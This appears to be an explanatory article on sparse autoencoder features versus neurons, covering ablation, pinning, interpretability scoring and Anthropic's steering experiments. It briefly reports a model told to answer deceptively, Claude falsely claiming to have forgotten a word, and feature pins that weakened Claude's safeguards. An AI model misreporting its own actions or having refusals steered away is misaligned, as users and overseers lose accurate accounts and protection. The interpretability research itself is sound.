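The positions an ablation covers matter because attention layers carry information between positions. A feature that is active on a name early in a sentence may influence the answer at the end only because a later layer copies information from the name to the last token. If the researcher ablates the feature only at the last token, the later layer still copies that information. Guo and colleagues show that if the feature is inactive at the last token, a prediction based only on its activation there would estimate that ablating it everywhere has zero effect, whatever the true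 effect.

The aircraft study shows how large the difference can be in an image classifier, where image positions take the place of tokens. When the researchers suppressed a feature only where it was most active, the score of the correct class fell by 0.007 on average. When they suppressed it everywhere, the score fell by 0.098, fourteen times as much. Suppressing random features everywhere had almost no effect.

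When an edit is applied at every token, pinning and ablation change different tokens. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 on three tokens of a 100-token passage and is off on the rest. Ablating it everywhere changes the vectors at those three tokens, while pinning it at 4 everywhere changes only the other 97. Even pinning a feature at an ordinary value therefore makes its concept seem present on every token, including punctuation, which doesn't happen in natural text.

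Researchers need to decide separately whether to edit the first token, because in many language models its activation vector is far longer than the others. Jørgensen and Hansen include the marker that opens the text when they pin a feature, whereas Guo and colleagues leave the first position out of their ablations. Two experiments described as "ablating feature i" may therefore have edited activations at different positions in the text.

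### A layer with two neurons and three features

A small example makes the difference between ablating a neuron and ablating a feature concrete. A layer has two neurons with activations a and b, and it represents three properties, of which exactly one is present on each token, always at strength 2. Their directions are

d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (0, 1), d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)

The three possible activation vectors are therefore (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1.2, 1.6). Both neurons are polysemantic: neuron a is active for properties 1 and 3, and neuron b for properties 2 and 3. An SAE with the same three directions and the following encoder identifies each property correctly:

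f_1 = ReLU(a − 0.75b)

f_2 = ReLU(b − 4a/3)

f_3 = ReLU(2.5a + 2.5b − 5)

On the token (1.2, 1.6), for example, f_1 is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, f_2 is 1.6 − 1.6 = 0, and f_3 is 3 + 4 − 5 = 2, so only feature 3 is active. The reconstruction is exact for all three vectors, so e is zero. The table shows how several edits change this token's vector. The last three columns show what the encoder would output if run again on the edited vector.

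| Edit | Edited vector | f_1 | f_2 | f_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Ablate feature 1 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Ablate feature 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set neuron a to zero | (0, 1.6) | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Set neuron b to zero | (1.2, 0) | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pin feature 1 at 2 | (3.2, 1.6) | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Pin feature 1 at 5 | (6.2, 1.6) | 5 | 0 | 14.5 |

Ablating feature 1 changes nothing, because it is not active. Setting neuron a to zero weakens property 3 and leaves a vector that points exactly along d_2, so the token now looks like a slightly weak case of property 2. If the model then predicts the wrong word, the researcher can't tell whether the error came from losing property 3 or from adding a property 2 that was never in the text. Setting neuron a to its average instead of zero would give different numbers. If the three properties are equally common,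 that average is 1.07, which leaves f_3 at 1.67.

Feature 1 and neuron a have the same direction, (1, 0), so ablating either one moves the vector along the same axis, by 0 for the feature and by 1.2 for the neuron. The difference comes entirely from the encoder. Its row for feature 1, (1, −0.75), is at right angles to d_3, so property 3 adds nothing to the feature's activation, but it does contribute to the neuron's. Real SAEs also learn encoder directions that are tilted away from the decoder directions in this way.

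An experiment on image models confirms that direction alone does not determine what an ablation does. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained several SAEs on the same layer from different random seeds and paired the features whose directions agreed best. Li then ablated each feature and, separately, its partner. A pair passed if the two effects on the model's output differed by no more than half the size of the first effect. Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the model and layer. As a check, Li altered copies of the SAEs by shuffling the encoder rows among the features while keeping every direction. No pair passed, even though the directions within each pair were identical.

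The last two rows of the table show a problem with pinning. When the researcher pins feature 1 at 5, the encoder outputs 5 for feature 1, as intended, but its output for feature 3 jumps from 2 to 14.5. As long as a feature stays above its threshold, its output changes by

(c − f_i) × (w_j · d_i)

where w_j is the encoder's row for feature j. Here w_3 is (2.5, 2.5), its product with d_1 is 2.5, and a move of 5 adds 12.5. The encoder learned to distinguish three vectors, and (6.2, 1.6) is not close to any of them. Pinning at 2, the feature's normal strength, also fails: feature 3 rises to 7, because properties 1 and 3 never occur together in the data.

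The example exaggerates the problem. Its encoder is correct only at strength 2, while a real SAE trains on features at many strengths and in many combinations. The language model also never runs the SAE's encoder, so the value 14.5 does not occur inside the model. But the model's later layers also learned from natural activations, and if they detect property 3 in a similar way, they will respond as though property 3 were present at about seven times its normal strength. Some of the effect the researcher credits to feature 1 would then come from property 3. This is a practical concern because Templeton and colleagues usually had to pin features in Claude 3 Sonnet outside their observed range to get interesting results.

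### Whether a unit is needed, and whether it is enough

Researchers ablate a unit to find out whether the model needs it for some behaviour. They pin a unit to find out whether it is enough to produce the behaviour where it would not otherwise occur. Neither result implies the other. If either of two features is enough to make the model write Arabic script, the model will still write it when only one of them is ablated. If the model needs both features, pinning them one at a time will not produce Arabic. Both conclusions also depend on the texts used. A feature that is enough to produce Arabic after a list of numbers may not be enough in the middle of a computer program.

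When d_i has length 1, ablating feature i moves x by exactly f_i, so the feature's natural activity limits the size of the edit. Li chose ablation because it "has no strength to tune". Ablation also usually keeps the edited vector fairly close to the original. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and ablated features that seemed to affect its choice between "True" and "False". Ablating 16 features changed the answer on 13 per cent of statements, and ablating 54 changed it on 27 per cent. The ablations removed only 5.7 per cent of the length of the residual stream vector on average, and every answer was still either "True" or "False".

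Ablating 16 features changed 86 of the model's answers on 800 statements from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The features were evidently needed for many of the model's "True" answers, whether or not those answers were correct. Ablating random sets of 16 features changed about 1 per cent of answers. This control is weaker than it looks because the random sets matched the original in size but not in activity. Most features in an SAE are off on any given token, so ablating a random set may have removed almost nothing.

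A small edit can change a model's output more than a large one. Guo and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and ablated two features in turn. The first had ranked highest in a statistical test for association with the answer, but ablating it barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the second, which had ranked 23rd, raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. They selected this example after the main analysis, so it shows that this can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

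The experimenter chooses c, so a pin can be arbitrarily strong. A strong enough push along almost any direction will change what a model writes, so a change under a strong pin is informative only if it fits what the feature responds to. Comparing the pin with equally strong pushes along other directions helps, as does reporting the results of weaker pins.

### Comparing like with like

A pinned feature and an ablated neuron are therefore not a fair comparison. Suppose a feature's highest natural activation is 5. Ablating it moves x by at most 5, whereas pinning it at ten times its maximum moves x by 50 wherever the feature is off. If pinning a feature has a dramatic effect and ablating a neuron does not, the size of the edit may fully explain the difference.

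A feature can look unimportant when ablated and decisive when pinned, even if its effect per unit of activation is the same in both tests. Suppose each unit adds 0.5 to the logit of one token, and only one other token is a serious candidate. On a text where the feature has an activation of 4 and its token leads by 5 logits, ablation cuts the lead to 3 and lowers the token's probability from 99.3 to 95.3 per cent. On a text where the feature is off and its token trails by 5 logits, pinning the feature at 4 raises the probability from 0.7 to 4.7 per cent, and pinning it at 20 raises it to 99.3 per cent.

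A fair test therefore compares ablated features with ablated neurons, or pinned features with pinned neurons, on the same texts and tokens. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) takes the second approach in an image model. It sets the activation of a feature or neuron to a chosen strength at every position in the image, and proposes measures of the resulting change that apply to both.

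The same operation can produce edits of different sizes. In the two-neuron example, ablating feature 3 on its own token moves the vector by 2, while setting neuron a to zero moves it by 1.2 and setting neuron b to zero moves it by 1.6. Researchers can rescale the edits to equal length, but length is only one measure of strength. Another is how much the edit changes the model's next-token probabilities. Researchers usually measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

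*Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method used to match the strength of two edits can change how they compare. The researchers took pairs of sentences, one calling for "is" and the other for "are". They changed a fixed group of features in one sentence by the difference between their activations in the two, then checked whether the model switched to the other verb. They computed the activations in two ways, with the SAE's own encoder and with a separate fitting procedure, and rescaled the second edit to match the first. On 304 new test cases in Llama 3.1 8B, the encoder's edit produced the other verb in 175. The fitting procedure's edit failed in 11 of those 175 when the researchers matched the total length of the edits, and in none when they matched the KL divergence.

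Neither measure was best in every test. In a Gemma model, on 24 cases that called for "himself" or "herself", the two edits agreed most closely when the researchers matched the edits' lengths separately at each token. Matching by KL divergence also requires running the model on the test cases first and using its outputs to set the strength, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as a way to diagnose disagreements between edits. Researchers who compare features with neurons should therefore say what the test held equal and check whether the ranking stays the same under a different choice.

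## Are features easier to interpret than neurons?

Researchers must show that a unit responds to Arabic and to little else before they can conclude that ablating it damaged a model's handling of Arabic. They have compared features and neurons on this point using human ratings, scores from language models and labelled text. In language models, features scored higher than neurons in all of these comparisons. The size of the gap depends on which texts a test samples and how it scores them, and SAEs trained on networks that have learned nothing also score highly on some of the tests.

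### Blind ratings in the one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgment more than any automated metric. Adam Jermyn, one of the team, rated a random set of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Jermyn formed a hypothesis about what each unit responds to and scored the unit out of 14. A unit could earn up to 3 points for Jermyn's confidence in the hypothesis, up to 5 for how well the tokens that activated the unit fitted the hypothesis, up to 3 for how well the output tokens the unit made more likely fitted it, and up to 3 for how specific the hypothesis was.

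Researchers usually interpret a unit by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The team had done this in earlier work but came to see it as a weakness, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic at the top of their range. They therefore divided each unit's range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. Jermyn scored 412 intervals in total, each separately against the overall hypothesis.

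The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 means Jermyn could not form a hypothesis, while the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The sample was small and Jermyn, the only rater, was on the team, but the rating was blind, so a bias towards features is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

### Automated scores

To cover more units, Bricken and colleagues used the language model Claude 2 to interpret them. They gave it 49 examples of text marked with a unit's activations, and it wrote a short description of what the unit responds to. In a new conversation, it used only this description to predict the unit's activation on each token of 60 new examples. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and true activations, which is 1 if the predictions put the tokens in the right order and about 0 if they do no better than chance. Features scored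 significantly higher than neurons.

A further test used the tokens that a unit promotes, meaning those it makes more likely to come next. Claude received the same description and 100 tokens, half drawn at random and half from those the unit promotes most, and had to pick out the promoted ones. Claude averaged 74 per cent for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The team excluded the ten most strongly promoted tokens because the description was partly based on them.

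The activation scores depend heavily on how the team chose the test examples. A typical feature is active on one token in a thousand to one in a million, so random text would hardly test it. The team therefore took half the examples from across each unit's active range. When they reweighted the results to match ordinary text, many features' scores fell almost to zero, while neurons' scores changed less.

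Reweighting greatly lowers the scores of rare units. For example, suppose a feature is active on one token in 10,000, and its description correctly picks out all of those tokens but also one in a thousand of the others. The description is right about 99.9 per cent of tokens, but the feature is active on only one in eleven of the tokens it picks out, and the correlation is about 0.3. The unweighted scores measure how well a description sorts a prepared mixture of examples, and a description that does this well may still raise many false alarms on ordinary text.

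Features could also score better simply because they are active less often. On the random examples, the average feature was off 88 per cent of the time and the average neuron only 54 per cent, and a unit that is active on nearly half of all tokens is hard to describe in a sentence. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, tested this by counting only the most active neurons on each token and treating the rest as off. The neurons became easier to interpret but still scored significantly below SAE features. To score a description, they had a language model read it and decide which passages, or which highlighted tokens, activate the unit. This takes less compute than predicting every activation. On 81 feature descriptions, scores from the highlighted-token test had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, so the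 automated scores are a reasonable but imperfect substitute for those ratings.

### Results from larger models

Templeton and colleagues repeated the activation test on 100 random features and 100 random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet, with Claude 3 Opus writing the descriptions and making the predictions. The features scored significantly higher on average, though the paper graphs the scores without giving the averages in its text. The team also inspected 50 features and 50 neurons by hand and found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts. On Google's Gemma 2 models, *The Knowledge Microscope* reports a score of about 0.6 for features, roughly four times the score for neurons.

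Neurons may have become a better unit of analysis since the one-layer study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that they are a practical unit for interpretability and that recent work on circuits has neglected them as a baseline. It suggests that newer MLP designs, which multiply two sets of activations together, may let a layer hold more features while keeping its activations sparse. But Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, the models that Paulo and colleagues studied, have MLPs of this design, and their neurons still scored well below features.

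### Are features just neurons under another name?

Training an SAE is useful only if it finds more than the neurons a researcher could have examined directly. In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues looked for the neuron whose activations best matched their Arabic-script feature over about 40 million examples. The closest was the neuron that responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part. They also searched the 20 examples that most strongly activated each neuron and found only one with Arabic, for a single neuron. A researcher studying that model one neuron at a time would probably never have noticed its mechanism for Arabic script.

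The same worry applies to Claude 3 Sonnet. Its SAEs were trained on the residual stream, but every earlier MLP layer writes to that stream, so a feature could be tracking a single neuron in one of those layers. Templeton and colleagues took a random subset of features from their smallest dictionary and correlated each one with every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82 per cent of the features, the highest correlation was 0.3 or lower. When the team compared random features with their best-matching neurons by eye, they found almost no resemblance in meaning.

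A correlation of 0.3 means that the neuron accounts for only 9 per cent of the variance in the feature's activation, so it is a poor substitute for the feature. But the correlation is still far higher than chance would produce. If a feature were unrelated to several hundred thousand neurons, and all the activations were independent and normally distributed, the highest correlation over 100,000 tokens would be only about 0.015. Real activations don't meet these assumptions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many features have something in common with particular neurons.

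Nanda's replication had similarly mixed results, with 92 per cent of features spread over many neurons. Nanda counted a feature as spread out, or dense, if the ten largest squared weights in its decoder direction made up less than 35 per cent of the sum of all its squared weights. Nanda was surprised by the result, having expected many features to depend on only a few neurons.

Nanda also computed the kurtosis of each feature's decoder weights, a measure of how much a few extreme values stand out from the rest. Almost all the features exceeded the known, low kurtosis of a random direction, some enormously. The typical feature therefore involves many neurons but weights some of them more heavily than chance would predict.

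How widely a feature is spread across neurons does not indicate how interpretable it is. Nanda found 6 of the first 8 features interpretable, including some fairly dense ones, but did not study the relationship systematically. Nanda also could not rule out that the SAE adds noise to its directions and that the true features involve fewer neurons.

### How well do the units separate known concepts?

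All the scores so far depend on a person or a language model finding the right words for a unit, a step that labelled text avoids. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) used five datasets in which every word or passage belongs to a known class, such as noun or verb for words and sports or business news for passages. They compared Gemma 2 2B's own units with the features of two SAEs, which had about 16,000 and 65,000 features.

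They first listed the 80 units with the highest average activation for each class and counted how many appeared on every list. For four parts of speech, the lists had about 38 per cent of their entries in common when the units were the model's own, and about 18 per cent when they were the smaller SAE's features. The larger SAE's lists overlapped less than the smaller one's on all five datasets.

A unit that is active for several classes may still tell them apart if its activation is, for example, near 50 for sports and near 100 for business. To capture this, the researchers compared the whole distribution of a unit's activations in each class. If there are k classes, H is the entropy of a distribution and M is the average of the k distributions, the score is

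separability = √[(H(M) − average H of the k distributions) / log₂ k]

The score is 0 if the unit behaves the same in every class and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. For example, if text has two classes and a unit has only two levels, high and low, the unit scores 0.34 when it is high on 70 per cent of one class and 30 per cent of the other. It scores 0.53 with 80 and 20 per cent, and 0.73 with 90 and 10 per cent. The table gives the averages over all units.

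| Dataset | Model's own units | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |

SAE features separated the classes better than neurons in every dataset, though the advantage was much smaller for emotions. Two details weaken this evidence. First, Fereidouni and colleagues define a "neuron" as one coordinate of a layer's hidden state, which normally means the residual stream. In theory, nothing makes a single coordinate of the residual stream meaningful, so it is an easier baseline to beat than a neuron inside an MLP layer. Second, the score gives a unit a perfect 1 whenever all its activations fall in a single class. A feature that is active on only two or three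 passages can score 1 by luck, and SAEs contain many rarely active features.

The choice of score can reverse the ranking. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that the raw coordinates of DINO, an image model, scored higher than SAE features on monosemanticity at every layer examined, but lower on automated interpretability. Anyone who claims that features are "more monosemantic" therefore needs to say which measure they used.

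### Labels that fit only the strongest activations

Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly, even when they also check weaker activations. The best-known case is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 of its activations from 0 (text unrelated to the bridge) to 3 (text that the label identifies cleanly). They did the same for three other features, all selected for their straightforward interpretations. Strong activations fitted the labels very well, but the fit worsened as activations weakened. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature is also weakly active on other bridges, tourist attractions and San Francisco landmarks.

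Software can reliably recognize Arabic characters, so researchers can measure how well the Arabic-script feature in the one-layer model fits its label at different activation strengths. Arabic tokens make up only 0.13 per cent of the training data but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises to 98 per cent where the activation is above 5 and falls to 25 per cent where the feature is barely active. Testing the label only on strong examples would miss most of the exceptions.

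Weak activations might be off-topic for several reasons. Templeton and colleagues suggest that a feature's strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is to that concept. Alternatively, the SAE may have learned a slightly wrong direction, other features may interfere, or the label may be wrong in a way that strong examples do not reveal. Under the first two explanations, the feature is sound but its label is too narrow, whereas a wrong direction is a fault in the feature itself.

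A feature can also do badly on a test because the test is flawed. Bricken and colleagues compared a feature that responds to DNA sequences with a simple program that looked for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. In some of their examples, the feature was active where the program found no DNA. In all but two of these, the text did concern DNA but contained something the program did not allow for, such as a space between groups of letters.

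Both Anthropic teams reply that strong activations matter most because they affect the output most. This is a good argument for any single token in a one-layer model, where effects on the logits are nearly proportional to activation. It is less conclusive for a whole text, because weak activations can be far more numerous, and their small effects add up. Bricken and colleagues addressed this for the Arabic feature by weighting each token by its activation, and most of the total still came from Arabic text. Templeton and colleagues add that rounding weak activations down to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse.

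Better sampling improves the labels but does not fully solve the problem. When Paulo and colleagues generated descriptions from only the top examples, the descriptions were concise and excluded irrelevant text well, but they did not cover many of the weaker activations. Descriptions based on the whole range covered more of them but were sometimes too vague to be useful. Missing the weaker activations matters particularly for ablation, because setting a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature to zero also removes its weak activity on other landmarks.

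### Readable features from random networks

Bricken and colleagues ran the automated activation test on SAE features from their transformer with its weights shuffled. These features had a higher median score than the trained model's, even though an SAE trained on a network that has learned nothing should not find meaningful features.

The reason is that many of the shuffled network's features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", at every level of activation. A description like "the word *span*" is easy to write and gives nearly perfect predictions. The trained model had fewer single-token features, and they were less consistent at weak activations. Among the remaining features, those from the trained model scored higher, while those from the shuffled network scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons.

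A network needs no training to produce single-token features. Each token enters it as a fixed vector, and multiplying by a random matrix does not scramble the information about which token it was. If the input is a sum of a few directions,

x = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + …

then multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = z_1 (W d_1) + z_2 (W d_2) + …

The strengths z are unchanged, and only the directions are new. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) give this argument as one possible explanation in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (previously titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*). They also found signs in toy experiments that random networks can make their inputs sparser.

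Their main experiments extended the control to Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on several randomized versions, then scored 100 features from each SAE. The scores for trained and randomized versions overlapped in the largest model, but the trained versions scored higher in the smallest ones. To check the scoring, they replaced every token's vector with fresh noise each time the token appeared, and scores fell to near chance. The test therefore detects whether features track something in the text, but not whether the network learned to compute it.

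Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they also measured how widely each feature's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. The spread increased from early layers to late ones in the trained models but stayed low in the randomized models. An increase is expected if later features respond to ideas rather than particular words. They explicitly do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

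Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized part of the SAE. In one version, each decoder direction had to stay close to its random starting point during training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. On Gemma 2 2B, a language model's descriptions of these features predicted, with an average accuracy of 0.88, which passages would activate them. The accuracy was 0.90 for an ordinary SAE, and guessing would give 0.5.

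This result is less damaging than it looks, because the encoder, which determines when a feature is active, trained freely. The limit on the decoder is also loose, since a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point. When the researchers froze the encoder's directions at random values, only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7. The experiment that limited the decoder does show that a feature can have a readable pattern of activity even when its decoder direction, which pinning adds to the model's activations, is mostly random. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not as a verdict against SAEs.

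The test of promoted output tokens is harder to pass in this way, because SAE training does not use the language model's output. When Bricken and colleagues ran the test on the shuffled transformer, the median accuracy was 50 per cent, the same as guessing. For the trained model, the median was 53 per cent for neurons and 74 per cent for features.

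## What did Anthropic's experiments with pinned and ablated features show?

A feature can be easy to interpret and still play no part in the model's predictions. Most of the scores on which features do better than neurons measure when a unit is active, so they cannot rule this out. Bricken et al. and Templeton et al. therefore also changed single features and recorded the effect on the output. The researchers could trace one feature's effects almost completely in the one-layer transformer, but the effects in Claude 3 Sonnet were more striking and much harder to trace.

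### The Arabic-script feature's effect on the logits

The most detailed case in the one-layer model is the Arabic-script feature, which Bricken and colleagues label A/1/3450. They first calculated its effect from the weights alone. The feature direction d gives the amount that the feature adds to each of the 512 neurons per unit of activation. Multiplying d by W_out gives the amount it adds to the residual stream, and the model's final matrix, W_U, turns that into logits. The one complication is layer normalization, a step that rescales the stream before the final matrix reads it, by an amount that depends on the whole vector. The team replaced this step with a fixed matrix, N:

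v = W_U N W_out d

The vector v has one entry, called a logit weight, for each token in the vocabulary. If a token's logit weight is 0.5, a feature activation of 4 adds about 2 to its logit, which multiplies its odds by about 7.4 if the other logits stay the same. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the team shifted the weights to make their median zero.

Most tokens have logit weights close to zero for this feature. A small, separate group has much higher weights and appears to consist of Arabic characters and tokens that help represent them. The tokenizer often splits an Arabic character into two single-byte tokens, and the feature especially promotes two bytes that often come first in these pairs.

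Other features also promote tokens that fit their labels. The DNA feature's top tokens are all combinations of nucleotide letters, such as AGT and GCC. The base64 feature separates promoted tokens from the rest less sharply, probably because many base64 tokens are also common in other text. For example, "fr" can be part of a base64 string or an abbreviation for French.

The many small logit weights around zero seem to be mostly noise. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random seed, trained an SAE on it, and looked for the feature whose activations best matched the Arabic one. The two features' activations correlated at 0.91, but their logit weights correlated at only 0.23. Arabic tokens scored high in both models, while the small weights on other tokens were barely correlated. The team attributes the small weights to superposition, reasoning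 that because the feature shares neurons with others, the model cannot set all of the feature's unwanted effects to zero.

In a more extreme pair, both features were active on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated. Only the full stop that follows "pone" had a high logit weight in both.

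### Ablating the feature on real text

A high logit weight does not prove that the model relies on the feature. The weight may be too small to matter at the feature's actual activations. The feature may be active only where other features have already made Arabic tokens very unlikely. Or the fixed matrix N may approximate layer normalization poorly. Ablating the feature on real text avoids all three problems, because it uses the real activations, leaves the other features in place and runs the real normalization step.

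Bricken and colleagues ablated the feature throughout each passage and recorded how the log-probability of each next token changed. The result is unusually easy to interpret in a one-layer model because no attention layer follows the MLP, so an edit at one token can change only the model's prediction at that token. If the feature is active on B in the sequence A, B, C, and ablating it lowers the probability of C, then its activity on B must have been helping the model predict C.

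In one short passage, the Arabic-script feature was active on every token. Ablating it made all the Arabic tokens less likely and the full stop more likely. The team found the same pattern in passages where the feature was strong and in others where it was about half as strong, and the effects were larger at higher activations. The only tokens in these passages that the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. This is unsurprising, since raising the probability of Arabic characters lowers the probability of other tokens, and one of those is sometimes the correct next token.

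The DNA feature is active on the characters 5'-, which often introduce a DNA sequence without being part of it. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed, as one would expect. The team showed such changes as coloured underlines on individual passages and did not give an average size, so the ablations are better evidence of which predictions a feature helps than of how much it helps them.

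### Pinning the feature on a list of numbers

Bricken and colleagues tested whether the Arabic-script feature is enough to produce Arabic where it is normally inactive. They used the prompt "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", which has an obvious continuation, because a one-layer model is too weak to continue most texts sensibly. When they pinned the feature at its highest observed value, the model wrote Arabic script instead of more numbers, which matched the feature's label.

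The first new token is the cleanest evidence in such a test. Each token a language model generates becomes part of its input, so once the pin has produced one Arabic character, that character also makes further Arabic more likely. Bricken and colleagues found features that sustain themselves this way without a pin, such as a base64 feature that promotes tokens that will activate it again at the next step. A long run of Arabic is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the pin may have been needed only at the start.

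### Why these effects are independent evidence

SAE training does not use W_out, the final matrix, or any information about which token came next. Arabic passages might produce similar activations only because they contain similar tokens, and the SAE could learn a feature for them even if the later weights ignored that direction.

If the direction reflected only the text, there would be no reason for it to promote Arabic tokens when multiplied by those weights. The control with shuffled weights supports this reasoning, since its features promoted tokens that did not fit their descriptions. Bricken and colleagues conclude that readable downstream effects must be a property of the trained model and cannot come from the text alone.

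The argument shows that the direction affects the output in a way that fits its label, but not that the direction is a single unit inside the model. The SAE might have merged several related directions that each promote some Arabic tokens, since their sum would also promote Arabic. The A/1 dictionary does contain several other features for Arabic and related scripts.

Keeping downstream effects out of training also has a drawback. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, point out that an SAE trained only to rebuild activations tends to neglect weak features that strongly affect the output. If a property adds little to the length of the activation vector, leaving it out adds little to the reconstruction error, however much the model depends on it. They propose improving training with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each activation.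 An SAE trained this way might find more influential features, but their influence would be weaker evidence that the method works because it would be expected.

### Pins in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues pinned features in a model that could hold a conversation and write code. They express each pin as a multiple of the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training data, such as 5×. Unlike a feature's natural activation, a pin can be negative, which pushes the residual stream opposite to the feature's direction.

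The clearest tests involve code, because code has definite right answers. One feature is active on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in the programming languages Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It is also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. The researchers concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code, though probably not all of them, and tested it in three ways:

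- They gave the model a correct Python function for adding two numbers, called it on 1 and 2, and pinned the feature at 3×. The model wrote an error message complaining that Python cannot add two integers, which it can.
- They gave the model a version with the misspelled variable and pinned the feature at −5×. Without the pin, the model correctly predicted an error message. With it, the model gave 3, the answer that the code would have produced without the misspelling.
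- They repeated the −5× pin but ended the prompt with the marker that invites a new line of Python. The model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected. They describe this last behaviour as sensitive to the exact prompt.

Pinning the feature made the model write an error message when there was no error, and the model made up an explanation to match.

The negative pins are harder to interpret. Pinning a feature at −5× removes its natural activity and then pushes much further in the same direction, and the researchers report no run that only set the feature to zero. The results therefore don't show whether the model needs this feature to detect the misspelling or has several ways of detecting it that a strong enough push can override.

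Another feature is active on the names of functions that perform addition. It is also active on the name of a function that calls an adding function, but not on the name of one that calls a multiplying function. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a function that multiplies its two inputs and asked for the result on 1 and 2. The model normally answered 2. When they pinned the addition feature at 5×, the model answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

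This is stronger evidence than a change of topic, because the label predicts one particular wrong answer and the model gave it. The feature also seems to matter when it isn't pinned. When the researchers gave the model code that involved an addition function, they estimated that this feature was among the ten with the most influence on the output.

The best-known feature Anthropic pinned was the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. At 10×, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic gave the example of asking "what is your physical form?" Claude usually replies that it has none, but the altered model replied that it was "the iconic bridge itself", according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge*. Pinning a feature for transport infrastructure at 5× had a milder effect, making the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not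 have.

Templeton and colleagues named all these features from texts that naturally activated them, but did most of the pinning in texts that did not. Pinning also worked in formatted conversations like those Claude has with its users, although the SAE's training data contained none. Both facts are evidence that the labels describe more than the texts the researchers read.

Pinning some features made the model's answers more accurate. When the researchers asked Claude to forget a word, it claimed to have done so, although a transformer can't delete part of the text in front of it. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the reply. When the team pinned this feature at 2× at that point, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget information. Pinning a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer. These results suggest that neither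 feature is the only way to get an honest reply. Some pins also weakened Claude's safeguards, so that it complied with requests it would normally refuse.

### How strong a pin has to be

The one-layer test pinned the feature at its maximum, but features in Claude 3 Sonnet usually had to be pinned more strongly. Templeton and colleagues typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the maximum, and the strength required varied by feature. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model usually broke down and might, for example, repeat one token indefinitely.

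They suspect that strong pins are necessary because they change only one feature, whereas in ordinary text several related features tend to be active together. Their own data contain a good example. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features were:

- the Golden Gate Bridge feature itself
- a feature for the word "bridge" in several languages
- a feature for phrases that include "Golden Gate"
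- a feature for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- a feature for famous landmarks

If five such features pushed the output in the same way with equal strength, one of them would have to be pinned at 5× to match their usual combined effect. The researchers did not report testing this explanation, which they could do by pinning the whole group at ordinary strengths and checking whether the effect was as large as that of one strong pin.

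The breakdown at 100× probably has a different cause. In most transformers, each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before processing it. If the component along the pinned direction is far larger than the rest of the vector, it takes up nearly all of the rescaled vector and leaves almost no room for information about the text. The later layers then receive nearly the same input at every token, so they might well keep producing the same output.

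Searching for a suitable strength makes each example weaker evidence. A researcher who tries several values and reports the most interesting result has more chances of finding a match with the label than one who fixes the strength in advance.

### The public demonstration

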